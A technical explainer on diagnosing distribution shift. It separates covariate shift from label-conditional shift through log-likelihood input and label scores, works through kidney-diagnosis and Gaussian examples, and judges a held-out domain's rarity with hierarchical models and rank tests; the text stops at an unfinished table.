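# Detecting when a held-out domain is rare relative to the training domains: covariate shift and label-conditional shift as separate diagnostics

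## Two ways a new domain can differ from the training data

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. Textbook methods assume that every example, in training and in use, comes from one fixed probability distribution. This assumption rarely holds exactly. For example, a company might train a diagnostic model on records from a few hospitals and sell it to others that have different patients and keep records differently. Sometimes the model works about as well at the new hospitals, and sometimes it fails badly. It can fail because the new inputs are of a kind that was rare in the training data, or because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, even for inputs that look familiar.

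Each example consists of an input x, which is a list of features (statisticians call them covariates), and a label y, the thing to predict. A domain is one source of such examples with its own joint distribution of x and y: one hospital, one US state, one style of image, one measurement site. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains. In slightly simplified notation,

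p(x, y) = Σ_d w_d P_d(x, y),

where P_d is the distribution of domain d and w_d is its share of the training data. A held-out domain has a share of zero. Its data play no part in training and serve only to test the model. One of the WILDS datasets contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and the benchmark trains on some of the hospitals and tests on another. With several domains to hand, a developer can also hold out each of them in turn, a scheme that the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) calls leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.

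### The two factors

Write p for the training distribution and q for the held-out one. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The training distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), which is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), which is how likely each label is given the input. The held-out distribution q(x, y) factors the same way, so if the two joint distributions differ, at least one factor must differ. Covariate shift is a difference between q(x) and p(x), and label-conditional shift is a difference between q(y|x) and p(y|x).

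In an invented example, a model predicts whether a patient's record will carry a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from one feature, whether the patient is over 70. In the training hospitals, 20% of patients are over 70. Doctors there diagnose the disease in 30% of the over-70s and 5% of everyone else, or 10% of patients overall. The model is then used at a new hospital.

Suppose the new hospital serves a retirement town, where 60% of patients are over 70, and nothing else differs. Then p(x) has changed but p(y|x) has not. The overall rate of diagnosis still doubles to 20%, because older patients, who have higher rates of disease, make up a larger share of the total.

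Suppose instead that the ages match those at the training hospitals, but the new hospital records the disease after one abnormal blood test, while the others waited for a second test three months later. The rates of diagnosis rise to 45% and 10%. A patient of a given age is now more likely to be labeled as having the disease, so this is label-conditional shift without covariate shift.

A real hospital would probably differ in both ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, treat this mixture as the normal case and identify missing variables as a source of label-conditional shift that is harder to spot than a new rule. Diet, exercise and smoking affect who falls ill, but medical datasets often omit them. If the new hospital's patients smoke more and the record has no field for smoking, p(y|x) changes even though human biology has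 not. If the record included smoking, the same difference between the hospitals would be covariate shift, so whether p(y|x) has changed depends on the choice of features.

Comparing the conditionals is also meaningful only for inputs that the training distribution covers. If no training hospital admitted children and the new one does, the training data don't show how often children receive the diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the relation has changed for them. Chen and Xia (2026) formalize this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If q gives probability to inputs outside the support of p (the region where p is positive), the average gap between the two conditionals is arbitrary.

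### Rival vocabularies

Researchers use the names for these shifts inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects published definitions of "covariate shift" that contradict one another. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's original definition, from 2000, required only that the density of x differ. Several later authors added the condition that p(y|x) stays fixed. One paper in the collection defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which is close to the opposite of that condition.

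Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the narrow definition of covariate shift, in which p(y|x) stays fixed. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues use it too, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), as do Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). This definition suits people who want to correct for a shift, because they can work from the assumption that p(y|x) is unchanged. It is awkward for diagnosis, because nobody can tell from a domain's inputs alone whether that assumption holds. It also leaves no name for a domain in which both p(x) and p(y|x) change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put that case among the "other" shifts, which they thought less common and, at the time, impossible to solve.

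From here on, covariate shift means any change in p(x), whatever happens to the labels. Chen and Xia use the term the same way. Like Liu and colleagues, they also call a change in p(x) "X shift" and a change in p(y|x) "Y|X shift". Another common name for Y|X shift is "concept shift".

"Label-conditional" can refer to the distribution of the label given the input, p(y|x), or to the distribution of inputs given the label, p(x|y). The second reading has some precedent. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for scientific applications of deep learning, includes a change in part of the input given the label among its "conditional shifts". Below, label-conditional shift always means a change in p(y|x), and class-conditional shift means a change in p(x|y).

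Label shift, which is distinct from label-conditional shift despite the similar name, occurs when the label frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y) stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector fitted in August to data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray. Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of two hospitals in places with different disease-control measures, where the prevalence of a disease differs but its symptoms are the same.

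The kidney example shows how label shift relates to the two factors. Suppose the diagnosis rate doubles from 10% to 20% because the disease becomes more common, while the age mix stays the same among the diagnosed and among the undiagnosed. Bayes' rule then gives the last row of this table.

| Hospital | Over 70 | Diagnosed among over-70s | Diagnosed among the rest | Diagnosed overall | Over-70s among the diagnosed |
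|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| New hospital, older patients | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| New hospital, new recording rule | 20% | 45% | 10% | 17% | 53% |
| New hospital, more disease (label shift) | 24% | 49% | 11% | 20% | 60% |

Label shift changes both p(x) and p(y|x), the first slightly and the second a good deal. It is therefore a combination of covariate shift and label-conditional shift, and someone who looked only at p(y|x) could easily mistake an outbreak for a new recording rule. The overall rate of diagnosis doesn't distinguish the cases, since it reaches 20% in two rows for unrelated reasons. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which changing p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed changes p(x|y) and may or may not change p(y).

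### Why the direction of causation matters

The joint distribution can be split as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). Both are equally valid mathematically, and the reason to prefer one is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

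Where the inputs cause the label, the mechanism is p(y|x). Amos Storkey, in his chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting the risk of lung cancer within five years from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk for a person with given habits. Where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanism is p(x|y), and p(y|x) depends on both that mechanism and how common the disease is. During an epidemic, a person with the same cough is more likely to have pneumonia. Storkey warns that a model of p(y|x) can perform well in this setting while nothing changes, but that this is no evidence it will perform well after a change. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives a general rule that a conditional distribution should be expected to stay the same across domains only if it predicts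 an effect from its cause.

Hospital records don't fit this neatly. Schölkopf and colleagues consider one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause, but a patient's record contains both causes and effects of disease. For example, age contributes to kidney disease, while an abnormal blood test is a result of it. The test is also a cause of the recorded diagnosis, because a doctor uses it to make that diagnosis. Similarly, Liu and colleagues expect label-conditional shift to be less likely for images, since people usually produce the label by looking at the picture.

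The split into p(x) and p(y|x) is usable whatever the causal structure, and it is practical because inputs usually arrive before labels, which may never arrive. The causal structure does affect how to interpret a change. If the label causes the inputs, a change in p(y|x) may reflect only a change in label prevalence.

### Different, rare and harmful

We learn little from asking only whether a held-out domain differs from the training data. No two hospitals have exactly the same patients, for example, and a statistical test will detect the difference if there are enough records. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical comparison of shift detectors, acknowledges that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign.

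Whether the domain is rare is a question about other domains. Suppose that the kidney model's training data come from twelve hospitals of equal size and that 20% is their average share of patients over 70. If every one of the twelve lies between 17% and 23%, a newcomer at 60% is far out of line. If they range from 3% to 65%, the newcomer is nothing special. The pooled training data have the same age distribution in both cases, so a test that compares the newcomer's ages with the pool cannot distinguish them. The same goes for a score computed from p(x) or p(y|x) alone, until someone sets it against the spread of scores among the training domains. (Koh and colleagues mention a different sort of rarity, a test domain that makes up a tiny share of the training data. A held-out domain always has a share of zero, so rarity in that sense cannot separate one held-out domain from another.)

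Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model's errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that, for raising alarms, the distinction between harmful and benign shifts matters more than the one between covariate and label shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when it raises the model's average loss too far above its level under normal conditions.

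A new domain can differ greatly from the training data with very little loss of accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of foundation models for tabular data, examined four datasets on which accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, about 4.84 percentage points. One of them concerned the readmission of diabetes patients. All five standard detectors in the study separated the shifted inputs from the original ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random shifted input above a random original one; guessing gives 0.5.) Koh and colleagues also found real shifts with no appreciable drop in performance, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations. They included only datasets with a substantial drop in their main benchmark, so its ten datasets cannot show how often a change of domain does harm.

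Accuracy can fall even when p(y|x) stays the same. The kidney model's only input is age, so its most accurate rule is to predict "no diagnosis" for everyone, because most patients have none, even among the over-70s. That prediction is right for 90% of patients in the training hospitals but only 80% in the retirement town, where hard cases are more common. A model fitted to limited data can lose more accuracy than this, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, because it may fit well only where training inputs were plentiful.

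Rarity and harm can each occur without the other. A hospital whose patients all belong to an insurer absent from every other hospital's records is rare, but this is harmless if the model gives the insurer no weight. If every hospital has its own rule for recording the disease, a model trained on twelve of them may do badly on any thirteenth, even if that hospital is no more unusual than the others.

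## Scoring held-out data by its probability under the training data

We can score a held-out domain by fitting a probability model to the training data and averaging the log probability that the model assigns to the domain's examples. Since log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x), this average is the sum of a score for the inputs and a score for the labels given the inputs.

The derivation starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p,

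KL(q(x, y) || p(x, y)) = E_q[log q(x, y) − log p(x, y)],

where E_q is the average over examples from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Factoring both distributions turns the difference inside the brackets into

[log q(x) − log p(x)] + [log q(y|x) − log p(y|x)],

and averaging each part over q gives the chain rule:

KL(q(x, y) || p(x, y)) = KL(q(x) || p(x)) + E_q(x) KL(q(y|x) || p(y|x)).

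The first term on the right measures covariate shift. The second measures label-conditional shift, averaged over inputs from the held-out domain. With natural logarithms, both are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

An appendix to *NICO++* (2022), an image benchmark, contains the same derivation with p and q swapped, so the averages run over the training data. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) similarly splits the total shift into the information an example's inputs give about whether it is a training or test example, and the additional information its label gives. Averaging over q is convenient here because, once we drop the log q terms, we only have to fit a density for p, and the training domains usually have much more data for that than the held-out domain does.

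Without the log q terms, what remains is the two scores. Writing H for entropy, the average of −log q under q itself, we get

input score = E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q(x)) + KL(q(x) || p(x)),

label score = E_q[−log p(y|x)] = E_q(x) H(q(y|x)) + E_q(x) KL(q(y|x) || p(y|x)).

### Why a high score does not prove shift

Each raw score is an entropy plus a divergence, and only the divergence measures shift. A domain with varied inputs or noisy labels gets high scores even if it matches the training distribution exactly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this decomposition to explain why a perfect density model can still assign higher average likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to data from the training distribution.

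Subtracting the score of fresh training data gives the excess score, which for inputs is KL(q(x) || p(x)) + H(q(x)) − H(p(x)). In practice we have only an estimate p̂, and the expression becomes

KL(q || p̂) − KL(p || p̂) + H(q) − H(p),

which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take as their starting point. The excess is negative if the held-out inputs have low enough entropy.

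For example, suppose a single feature has a standard normal distribution in training. Then −log p(x) is a constant plus x²/2, and the excess input score is half the change in the average of x². A held-out domain with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 has an excess of −0.375 nats, although its divergence from the training distribution is 0.32 nats. A domain with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 has an average x² of exactly 1. Its excess is zero but its divergence is 0.51 nats, so a low score doesn't rule out shift either.

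The excess can also change if we record the feature on a nonlinear scale. If the held-out domain has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, recording e^x instead of x raises the excess from 4.5 to 7.5 nats, while the divergence stays at 4.5. Switching from meters to centimeters doesn't affect the excess, because it adds the same constant to every score and the subtraction removes it.

One remedy is to score inputs by the ratio of a second density r to p. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this works better than using p alone because the entropy of q cancels. The average of log r(x) − log p(x) over the held-out inputs is KL(q || p) − KL(q || r), which reduces to KL(q || p) when r equals q. A domain classifier trained to tell training inputs from held-out inputs estimates the ratio of q to p without fitting either density. It needs a sample of held-out inputs, but not their labels.

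Entropy also distorts the label score, and can make pure covariate shift look like a change in p(y|x). In the kidney example, the diagnosis is harder to predict for patients over 70 because their rate of diagnosis is closer to 50%. The average of −log p(y|x) is 0.611 nats for them and 0.199 for everyone else. The label score is therefore 0.281 in the training hospitals and 0.446 in the retirement town, where a larger share of patients are over 70. The town's excess label score is 0.165 nats, although its p(y|x) is unchanged. This is larger than the excess of 0.143 at the hospital with the new recording rule, where p(y|x) did change.

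A better baseline for the label score is the average entropy of the fitted p(y|x) over the held-out inputs, which is the score expected if the held-out labels followed p(y|x). With this baseline, the excess is zero in the retirement town and still 0.143 in the hospital with the new rule. If a hospital with the usual age mix diagnosed half as many patients in each group, its labels would be easier to predict than the training labels, and its excess would be −0.084. A large departure from zero in either direction is therefore worth investigating.

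### The procedure

The first step is to choose the features. The label score should use the same features as the predictive model, since leaving one out can turn covariate shift into label-conditional shift. For the input score, fewer features make the density easier to estimate. Density estimates can fail badly on raw images but have a better record on tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, fitted normalizing flows to 47 tabular datasets and used −log p(x) to detect anomalies. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that maps data to a simple distribution, which makes the density computable. The flows reached a mean AUROC of 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods compared. Kim and colleagues attribute this to weaker correlations between features and lower dimension. Most of the datasets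 have fewer than 100 features, while a small image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072.

With images or text, we can replace the raw input with an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from it. Kim and colleagues also tested ten datasets of embeddings, and the flows' AUROC ranged from 0.95 on CIFAR-10 to 0.50, no better than guessing, on film reviews. An embedding can discard the information that changed. All these tests concern single anomalous examples, whereas a domain's score is an average over many, which reduces noise but not the bias from entropy.

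The next step is to hold back some examples from every training domain as a baseline. These examples can't be used to fit the density model, because a flexible model gives too high a probability to the points it was fitted to.

The next step is to fit p(x) to the inputs of the pooled training domains. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of the standard estimators. Kernel density estimates depend on a smoothing bandwidth and degrade quickly as features are added, Gaussian mixtures require a choice of the number of components, and flows must be trained anew for each dataset. The paper presents ICED, a network pretrained on synthetic tables that takes a dataset and returns log densities for new points without any fitting. Its output is correct only up to an unknown constant, which would cancel when we subtract the baseline.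 But its training also rescaled each dataset's log densities to a common range, and only required low-density points to fall below that range. ICED can therefore rank inputs from typical to unusual, but differences between its scores are not in nats, and it may not separate a distant domain from a very distant one.

The label score uses a model of p(y|x) fitted to the same training examples with their labels. For classification, this can be any classifier that outputs probabilities, and the score is its log loss on the held-out domain. For a continuous label, the model must give a whole distribution at each x. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compares ways of estimating that distribution on 39 datasets. With 1,000 training examples, one of three pretrained tabular models had the best density loss on 36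 of the datasets. The benchmark's measures include the mean log-likelihood of test data, which is the label score with its sign reversed.

The pretrained models were weaker on calibration, where they sometimes did worse at larger sample sizes than neural networks trained for the task. Poor calibration matters here because a predictive distribution that is too narrow inflates the label score wherever the prediction is off. Izbicki and Rodrigues also drew training and test examples at random from the same datasets, so their results don't show how good the estimates are far from the training inputs, where a diagnosis of shift needs them.

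The last step is to average −log p(x) and −log p(y|x) over the held-out domain and subtract the corresponding averages for the held-back training examples. If label noise varies with x, the label score should use the implied baseline instead. The variation between examples gives a standard error for each average, but it doesn't determine whether the domain is rare.

### Starting from the label instead

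The chain rule works just as well for the other factorization, p(y) p(x|y):

KL(q(x, y) || p(x, y)) = KL(q(y) || p(y)) + E_q(y) KL(q(x|y) || p(x|y)).

The scores are now the averages of −log p(y) and −log p(x|y). The total divergence is the same, but it is split differently. In the kidney hospital where the only change was that the disease became more common, the total is 0.044 nats. The split that starts from x puts 0.006 of this in the inputs and 0.039 in the relation (rounded), while the split that starts from y puts all of it in p(y). If label shift is the likely explanation, the second split is easier to interpret.

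When the label causes the inputs, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modeling p(x|y) and then computing p(y|x) with Bayes' rule. Even when p(x|y) is simple, p(y|x) can have a complicated shape. For a task with a few classes, the class-conditional densities also give p(x), which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over the classes.

Class-conditional densities are easier to fit than a single p(x) if there are few classes, many examples of each, and few features. The inputs within a class often form one cluster, while the pooled data would form several. Each density is fit only to examples of its own class, so rare classes are a problem, and a continuous label has no classes to condition on. Fitting p(x|y) also means modeling as many dimensions as the input has. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label-shift methods tend to work with objects that look like labels, which are often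 low-dimensional, but this applies only to p(y). *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) derives a classifier from class-conditional densities but then trains a classifier for the labels directly, because the constant that makes each density integrate to one is typically intractable for high-dimensional inputs.

### Three cases

In the following example, the training inputs come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are y = 2x plus noise that is also N(0, 1). Suppose the fit is perfect, so that the model predicts 2x and its distribution for y is N(2x, 1). Then

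−log p(x) = 0.919 + x²/2,

−log p(y|x) = 0.919 + (y − 2x)²/2.

On fresh training data, x² and (y − 2x)² both average 1, so both baselines are 1.419 nats. The model's mean squared error is also 1, all of it due to noise.

**Case A.** The held-out inputs come from N(3, 1), and the relation is the same. The average of x² is now 3² + 1 = 10, so the input score is 5.919 and its excess is 4.5 nats. With only 100 examples, the standard error would be about 0.3, so the shift is easy to detect. But y − 2x is still noise, so the excess label score is 0 and the squared error stays at 1. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) studies this favorable case, in which p(y|x) is the same in both domains and the model family contains the true p(y|x), and concludes that maximum likelihood estimation is sufficient.

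**Case B.** The inputs follow the training distribution, so the excess input score is 0. The labels are y = 2x + 2 plus noise, so the average of (y − 2x)² is 2² + 1 = 5. This gives an excess label score of 2 nats and a squared error of 5.

In **case C**, the true relation in every domain is 2x up to x = 2 and flat at 4 beyond that. Only 2.3% of training inputs exceed 2, so a straight line fitted to the training data is close to 2x (its slope is about 1.95), and we use 2x for simplicity. The held-out inputs come from N(3, 1), and 84% of them exceed 2. Above 2, the line is too high by 2(x − 2). The square of this gap, which is zero below 2, averages 7.7 over the held-out inputs. The squared error is therefore about 8.7, and the excess label score is half of 7.7, or about 3.85 (3.84 if we allow for the few training points beyond 2, which raise the baseline slightly). This is nearly twice the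 excess label score of case B, although no relation changed. The excess would have been zero with the true p(y|x) in place of the fitted one.

### Splitting the error

Squared error can be divided in a way that separates B from C. Let m_p(x) and m_q(x) be the mean label at x in the training and held-out distributions, f(x) the model's prediction, and v_q(x) the variance of the label noise in the held-out domain. The expected squared error at x is

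v_q(x) + (m_q(x) − f(x))²,

and the difference inside the square has two parts:

m_q − f = (m_q − m_p) + (m_p − f).

The first part is relation change. The second is the model's failure to match the relation in its training domains, which we can call estimation error where training data are scarce and extrapolation error where there are almost none.

| Case | Excess input score | Excess label score | Squared error | m_q − m_p | m_p − f |
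|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4.5 | about 3.85 | about 8.7 | 0 | 4 − 2x beyond x = 2 |

The two parts need different fixes. In case C, more training data with x above 2 would show the bend, which a more flexible model could then fit. In case B, more data from the training domains would only fit the model more closely to the wrong line. The function y = 2x + 1 has a squared error of 2 in both domains, and no single function of x gets below 2 in both. Federici and colleagues prove more generally that, when error is measured as KL divergence, the training and test errors of any model add up to at least a fixed multiple of the label-conditional shift.

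The two parts can also cancel, because the split comes before the squaring. In case C's training domains, the relation flattens at x = 2. If it instead continues along 2x in a held-out domain, the relation changes by 2x − 4 beyond that point, and the fitted line misses the training relation by the same amount in the opposite direction. The model's predictions in the new domain are then exactly right, and the excess label score is close to zero despite the large change in the relation. A low label score is therefore good evidence that the model's predictions hold up, but weaker evidence that the relation is the same.

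### Reading the two scores together

| | Label score near baseline | Label score high |
|---|---|---|
| **Input score near baseline** | Little sign of shift. Expect roughly the training error. | Case B. Relation change, or noisier labels. More data from the training domains won't help. |
| **Input score high** | Case A. New inputs, but the model carries over. Expect roughly the training error, or more if labels are noisier at these inputs. | Case C, a change of relation, or both. The error is large, and its source is unclear. |

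A result in the top left cell is reassuring only about averages. A small group of patients for whom the relation between inputs and label has reversed will barely change the label score. A difference in entropy can also hide a shift of inputs, as it did for the domain whose average x² happened to be 1.

In the top right cell, the inputs are familiar, so extrapolation is unlikely to be the cause. The mean relation may still be the same, though. If the noise in the held-out domain has a standard deviation of 2 and nothing else differs, the excess label score is 1.5 nats and the squared error is 4, but 2x is still the best prediction.

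The bottom left cell is common if whatever makes the inputs unusual has little to do with the label. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cow against an unfamiliar background. It shows that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a model can recover the correct label however extreme the change is, as long as the change affects only a limited part of the input. The model can handle a change that affects every pixel, such as a new camera angle, only if the change is moderate and the classes are well separated. Without such assumptions, predicting outside the training data is an ill-posed problem.

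A better score cannot remove the ambiguity in the bottom right cell. Imagine a second world in which the relation is 2x everywhere in the training domains and flattens at 2 only in the held-out domain, so that, unlike in case C, the relation really has changed. The held-out data have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, and the training data differ only in the 2.3% of inputs beyond 2. The fitted line is 2x in both worlds, and all the scores are the same apart from the small correction to the baseline.

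Some published measures of label-conditional shift have this ambiguity because they train one model on each domain, apply each to the other's data, and treat the resulting errors or disagreements as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, tested such a measure on synthetic data where this relation was fixed. The measure rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs of the two domains moved apart. *NICO++* estimates label-conditional shift with a similar pair of models and reports values of 0.43 to 0.54 for PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, against 0.15 to 0.19 for its own images. People would label a dog as a dog in any of these styles, so part of the PACS figure is probably due to models failing on styles they were not trained on.

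Oda's alternative uses two domain classifiers, one that takes only x as input and one that takes both x and y. The difference between their log losses on fresh data measures how much the label helps identify an example's domain once x is known. On the same synthetic data, this difference stayed within 0.002 of zero. However, if the inputs alone nearly determine the domain, the label can add little, whether or not the relation between x and y changed. Oda therefore treats a small difference as inconclusive when the domains' inputs are far apart, and defers the decision.

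The conclusion is similar if the fitted p(y|x) widens where training data are sparse. Suppose its standard deviation at the new inputs is 3 instead of 1. The excess label score in case C then falls from 3.85 to about 1.1 nats. The excess is close to zero when measured against the model's own baseline for such inputs, which is about 2.5 nats. An error of this size is expected under so wide a distribution, so it is not evidence of a changed relation.

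Labels from the training domains at the inputs in question would settle which of the two explanations is right. With 10,000 training examples, about 230 lie beyond x = 2. In case C, their labels fall below the line 2x by an average of 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.08, while in the second world they scatter evenly around it. With 100 training examples, only two or three lie beyond x = 2, so choosing between the explanations requires outside knowledge of how the labels arise.

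## Judging rarity against the spread among training domains

Whether a held-out domain's excess score is rare depends on how much scores vary among domains. An ordinary significance test on the data points ignores this variation.

Suppose that each domain has its own mean, that these means follow N(0, 1), and that the points within a domain scatter around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. A new domain has 1,000 points with an average of 1.5. If we test that average against a fixed mean of 0, the standard error is 1/√1000, or about 0.032, so the domain lies about 47 standard errors from 0. But the domain means have a standard deviation of 1, so the new domain is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the center of the domains, and roughly 13% of domains are at least as far out.

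With 10 points each, about 55% of the domains in this population would fail the test against 0 at the 5% level. With 1,000 points each, about 95% would fail, and the share approaches 100% as the datasets grow. More points from the new domain help us estimate its mean, but we need other domains to learn how much domain means vary.

### The two-level model

Statisticians describe this situation with a two-level, or hierarchical, model. We first draw a domain from a population of domains and then draw data points from that domain:

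θ_k ~ g(θ | φ), then z_k1, …, z_kn ~ P(z | θ_k).

Each z is an input with its label, θ_k describes the distribution of domain k, and φ describes the population of domains (in the example, the center and spread of the domain means).

Points from one domain share the same θ_k, so they are not independent draws from the population. In the example, 1,000 points from one domain locate the population's center no more precisely than two points from two separate domains would. Standard conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets without assuming a particular distribution, requires exchangeable data points. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) point out in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* that medical databases with several observations per patient don't meet this requirement.

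*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines a weaker condition, hierarchical exchangeability. It requires the joint probability of the data to stay the same when whole domains are swapped, and when points within a domain are swapped. In the paper's example, a study samples classrooms, then children within each classroom, and predicts the test score of a child from a new classroom. The number of points in each domain is also drawn at random. This matters because a held-out hospital with 50 records has a noisier score than training hospitals with 5,000, and may look extreme for that reason alone. Subsampling every domain to the same size removes the problem.

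The model also gives a probability for a whole new dataset. If D_1, …, D_K are the training datasets and D_new consists of the points z_1, …, z_n, then

p(D_new | D_1, …, D_K) = ∫ [ ∫ Π_j P(z_j | θ) g(θ | φ) dθ ] π(φ | D_1, …, D_K) dφ,

where π is the posterior distribution of φ given the training datasets. The inner integral averages over the domains that the population could produce, and the outer one over our uncertainty about the population. The product over points is inside both integrals, so a single θ has to account for all the points together. If we instead multiply the pooled densities of the individual points, we count the same displacement n times. In the example, the pooled points follow N(0, 2), and moving the new domain's mean from 0 to 1.5 lowers the log of that product by 562.5 nats. It lowers the log predictive density of the dataset, with φ known, by only 1.1 nats.

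If input distributions and input-label relations vary independently across the population of domains, the predictive density factors into one term for the inputs and one for the labels given the inputs. We can then judge each kind of shift against its own spread among the training domains.

### Estimating the spread from a few domains

A simpler option is to apply the two-level model to the scores, so that each training domain contributes one number. Meta-analysts do something similar when they combine K medical studies to predict the true effect in the next one. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) uses the standard model, in which the true effects follow N(μ, τ²) and each study measures its own effect with error. With few studies, τ is very uncertain, but the usual formulas insert a single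 estimate of it. In simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the next study's true effect much less than 95% of the time, particularly with only five studies. Noma and Schwarzer instead draw many plausible values of τ and, for each, a plausible μ and a new effect. Their intervals were wider, and their coverage was closer to 95%.

Suppose the K training domains are large and their scores have a sample standard deviation of s. If the scores are normal across domains, a new domain is unusual at the 5% level when its score differs from their mean by more than t·s·√(1 + 1/K), where t is the 97.5% point of the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The threshold rises from 2.3s with twelve training domains to 5.0s with three.

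However, the normality assumption is doubtful. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) acknowledges that it may fail for the effects of medical studies, and it is even less plausible for excess scores. In the example, a domain with mean m has an excess input score of (m² − 1)/4 against the pool, which can't fall below −0.25 but has no upper limit.

### The rank test

A rank test makes no assumption about the shape of the population. We take all K + 1 domains, including the held-out one, fit the density or the classifier to K of them, and score the one left out. We repeat this until every domain has a score. The p-value is the share of domains that score at least as high as the held-out domain, which counts itself:

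p = #{i : s_i ≥ s_new} / (K + 1).

For the label score, where a departure in either direction is of interest, s can be the absolute value of the excess.

If the domains are exchangeable and no scores tie, the held-out domain is equally likely to have any rank, so it ranks highest with probability exactly 1/(K + 1). Ties only make the test more conservative. Even a very poor density estimate doesn't cause more false alarms, though it makes the test less likely to detect a rare domain. In the example with 19 training domains, we would expect two or three of them to score at least as high as the held-out domain, for a p-value of 0.15 or 0.20.

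*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the same idea for single data points, as a permutation test of whether a new point is an outlier. Economists use it for whole states or countries and call it a placebo test. To estimate the effect of a policy that one state adopted, they predict that state's later outcomes from a weighted average of other states. They then do the same for every other state, as if it had adopted the policy, and compare the prediction errors. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) applies the test to a 1988 California law that raised cigarette taxes. California ranked first among 39 states, so its p-value was 1/39, or 0.026.

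The full procedure requires K + 1 fits. If the training domains were scored only against each other, each of their scores would come from a model fitted to K − 1 domains, while the held-out domain's score would come from a model fitted to K. The scores would then not be exchangeable, and the test would not be exact. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with prediction intervals. In its experiments, intervals based on quantiles of the leave-one-domain-out predictions failed to meet targets such as a 95% probability of covering at least 90% of a new domain's examples. The paper's proven method uses the lowest and highest of those predictions, which makes the intervals wider.

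Fitting the score once on some of the training domains and ranking the new domain among the rest takes little computation and remains exact, but it leaves fewer domains in the ranking. In experiments on neurochemical sensing and species classification, Duchi and colleagues found that repeated fitting gave smaller prediction sets when there were few training domains, while splitting the domains gave smaller sets when there were many.

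### The limits of a small number of domains

With K training domains, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(K + 1). The minimum is 0.25 for three domains and about 0.077 for the twelve hospitals in the kidney example. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen domains. If we test both the input score and the label score and want an overall false alarm rate of at most 5%, we can test each at 0.025, which requires at least thirty-nine domains.

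Many standard benchmarks have too few domains for judging a held-out domain's rarity against the spread among training domains. The domain counts in the table come from *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024).

| Dataset | Domains in total | Smallest p-value with one held out |
|---|---|---|
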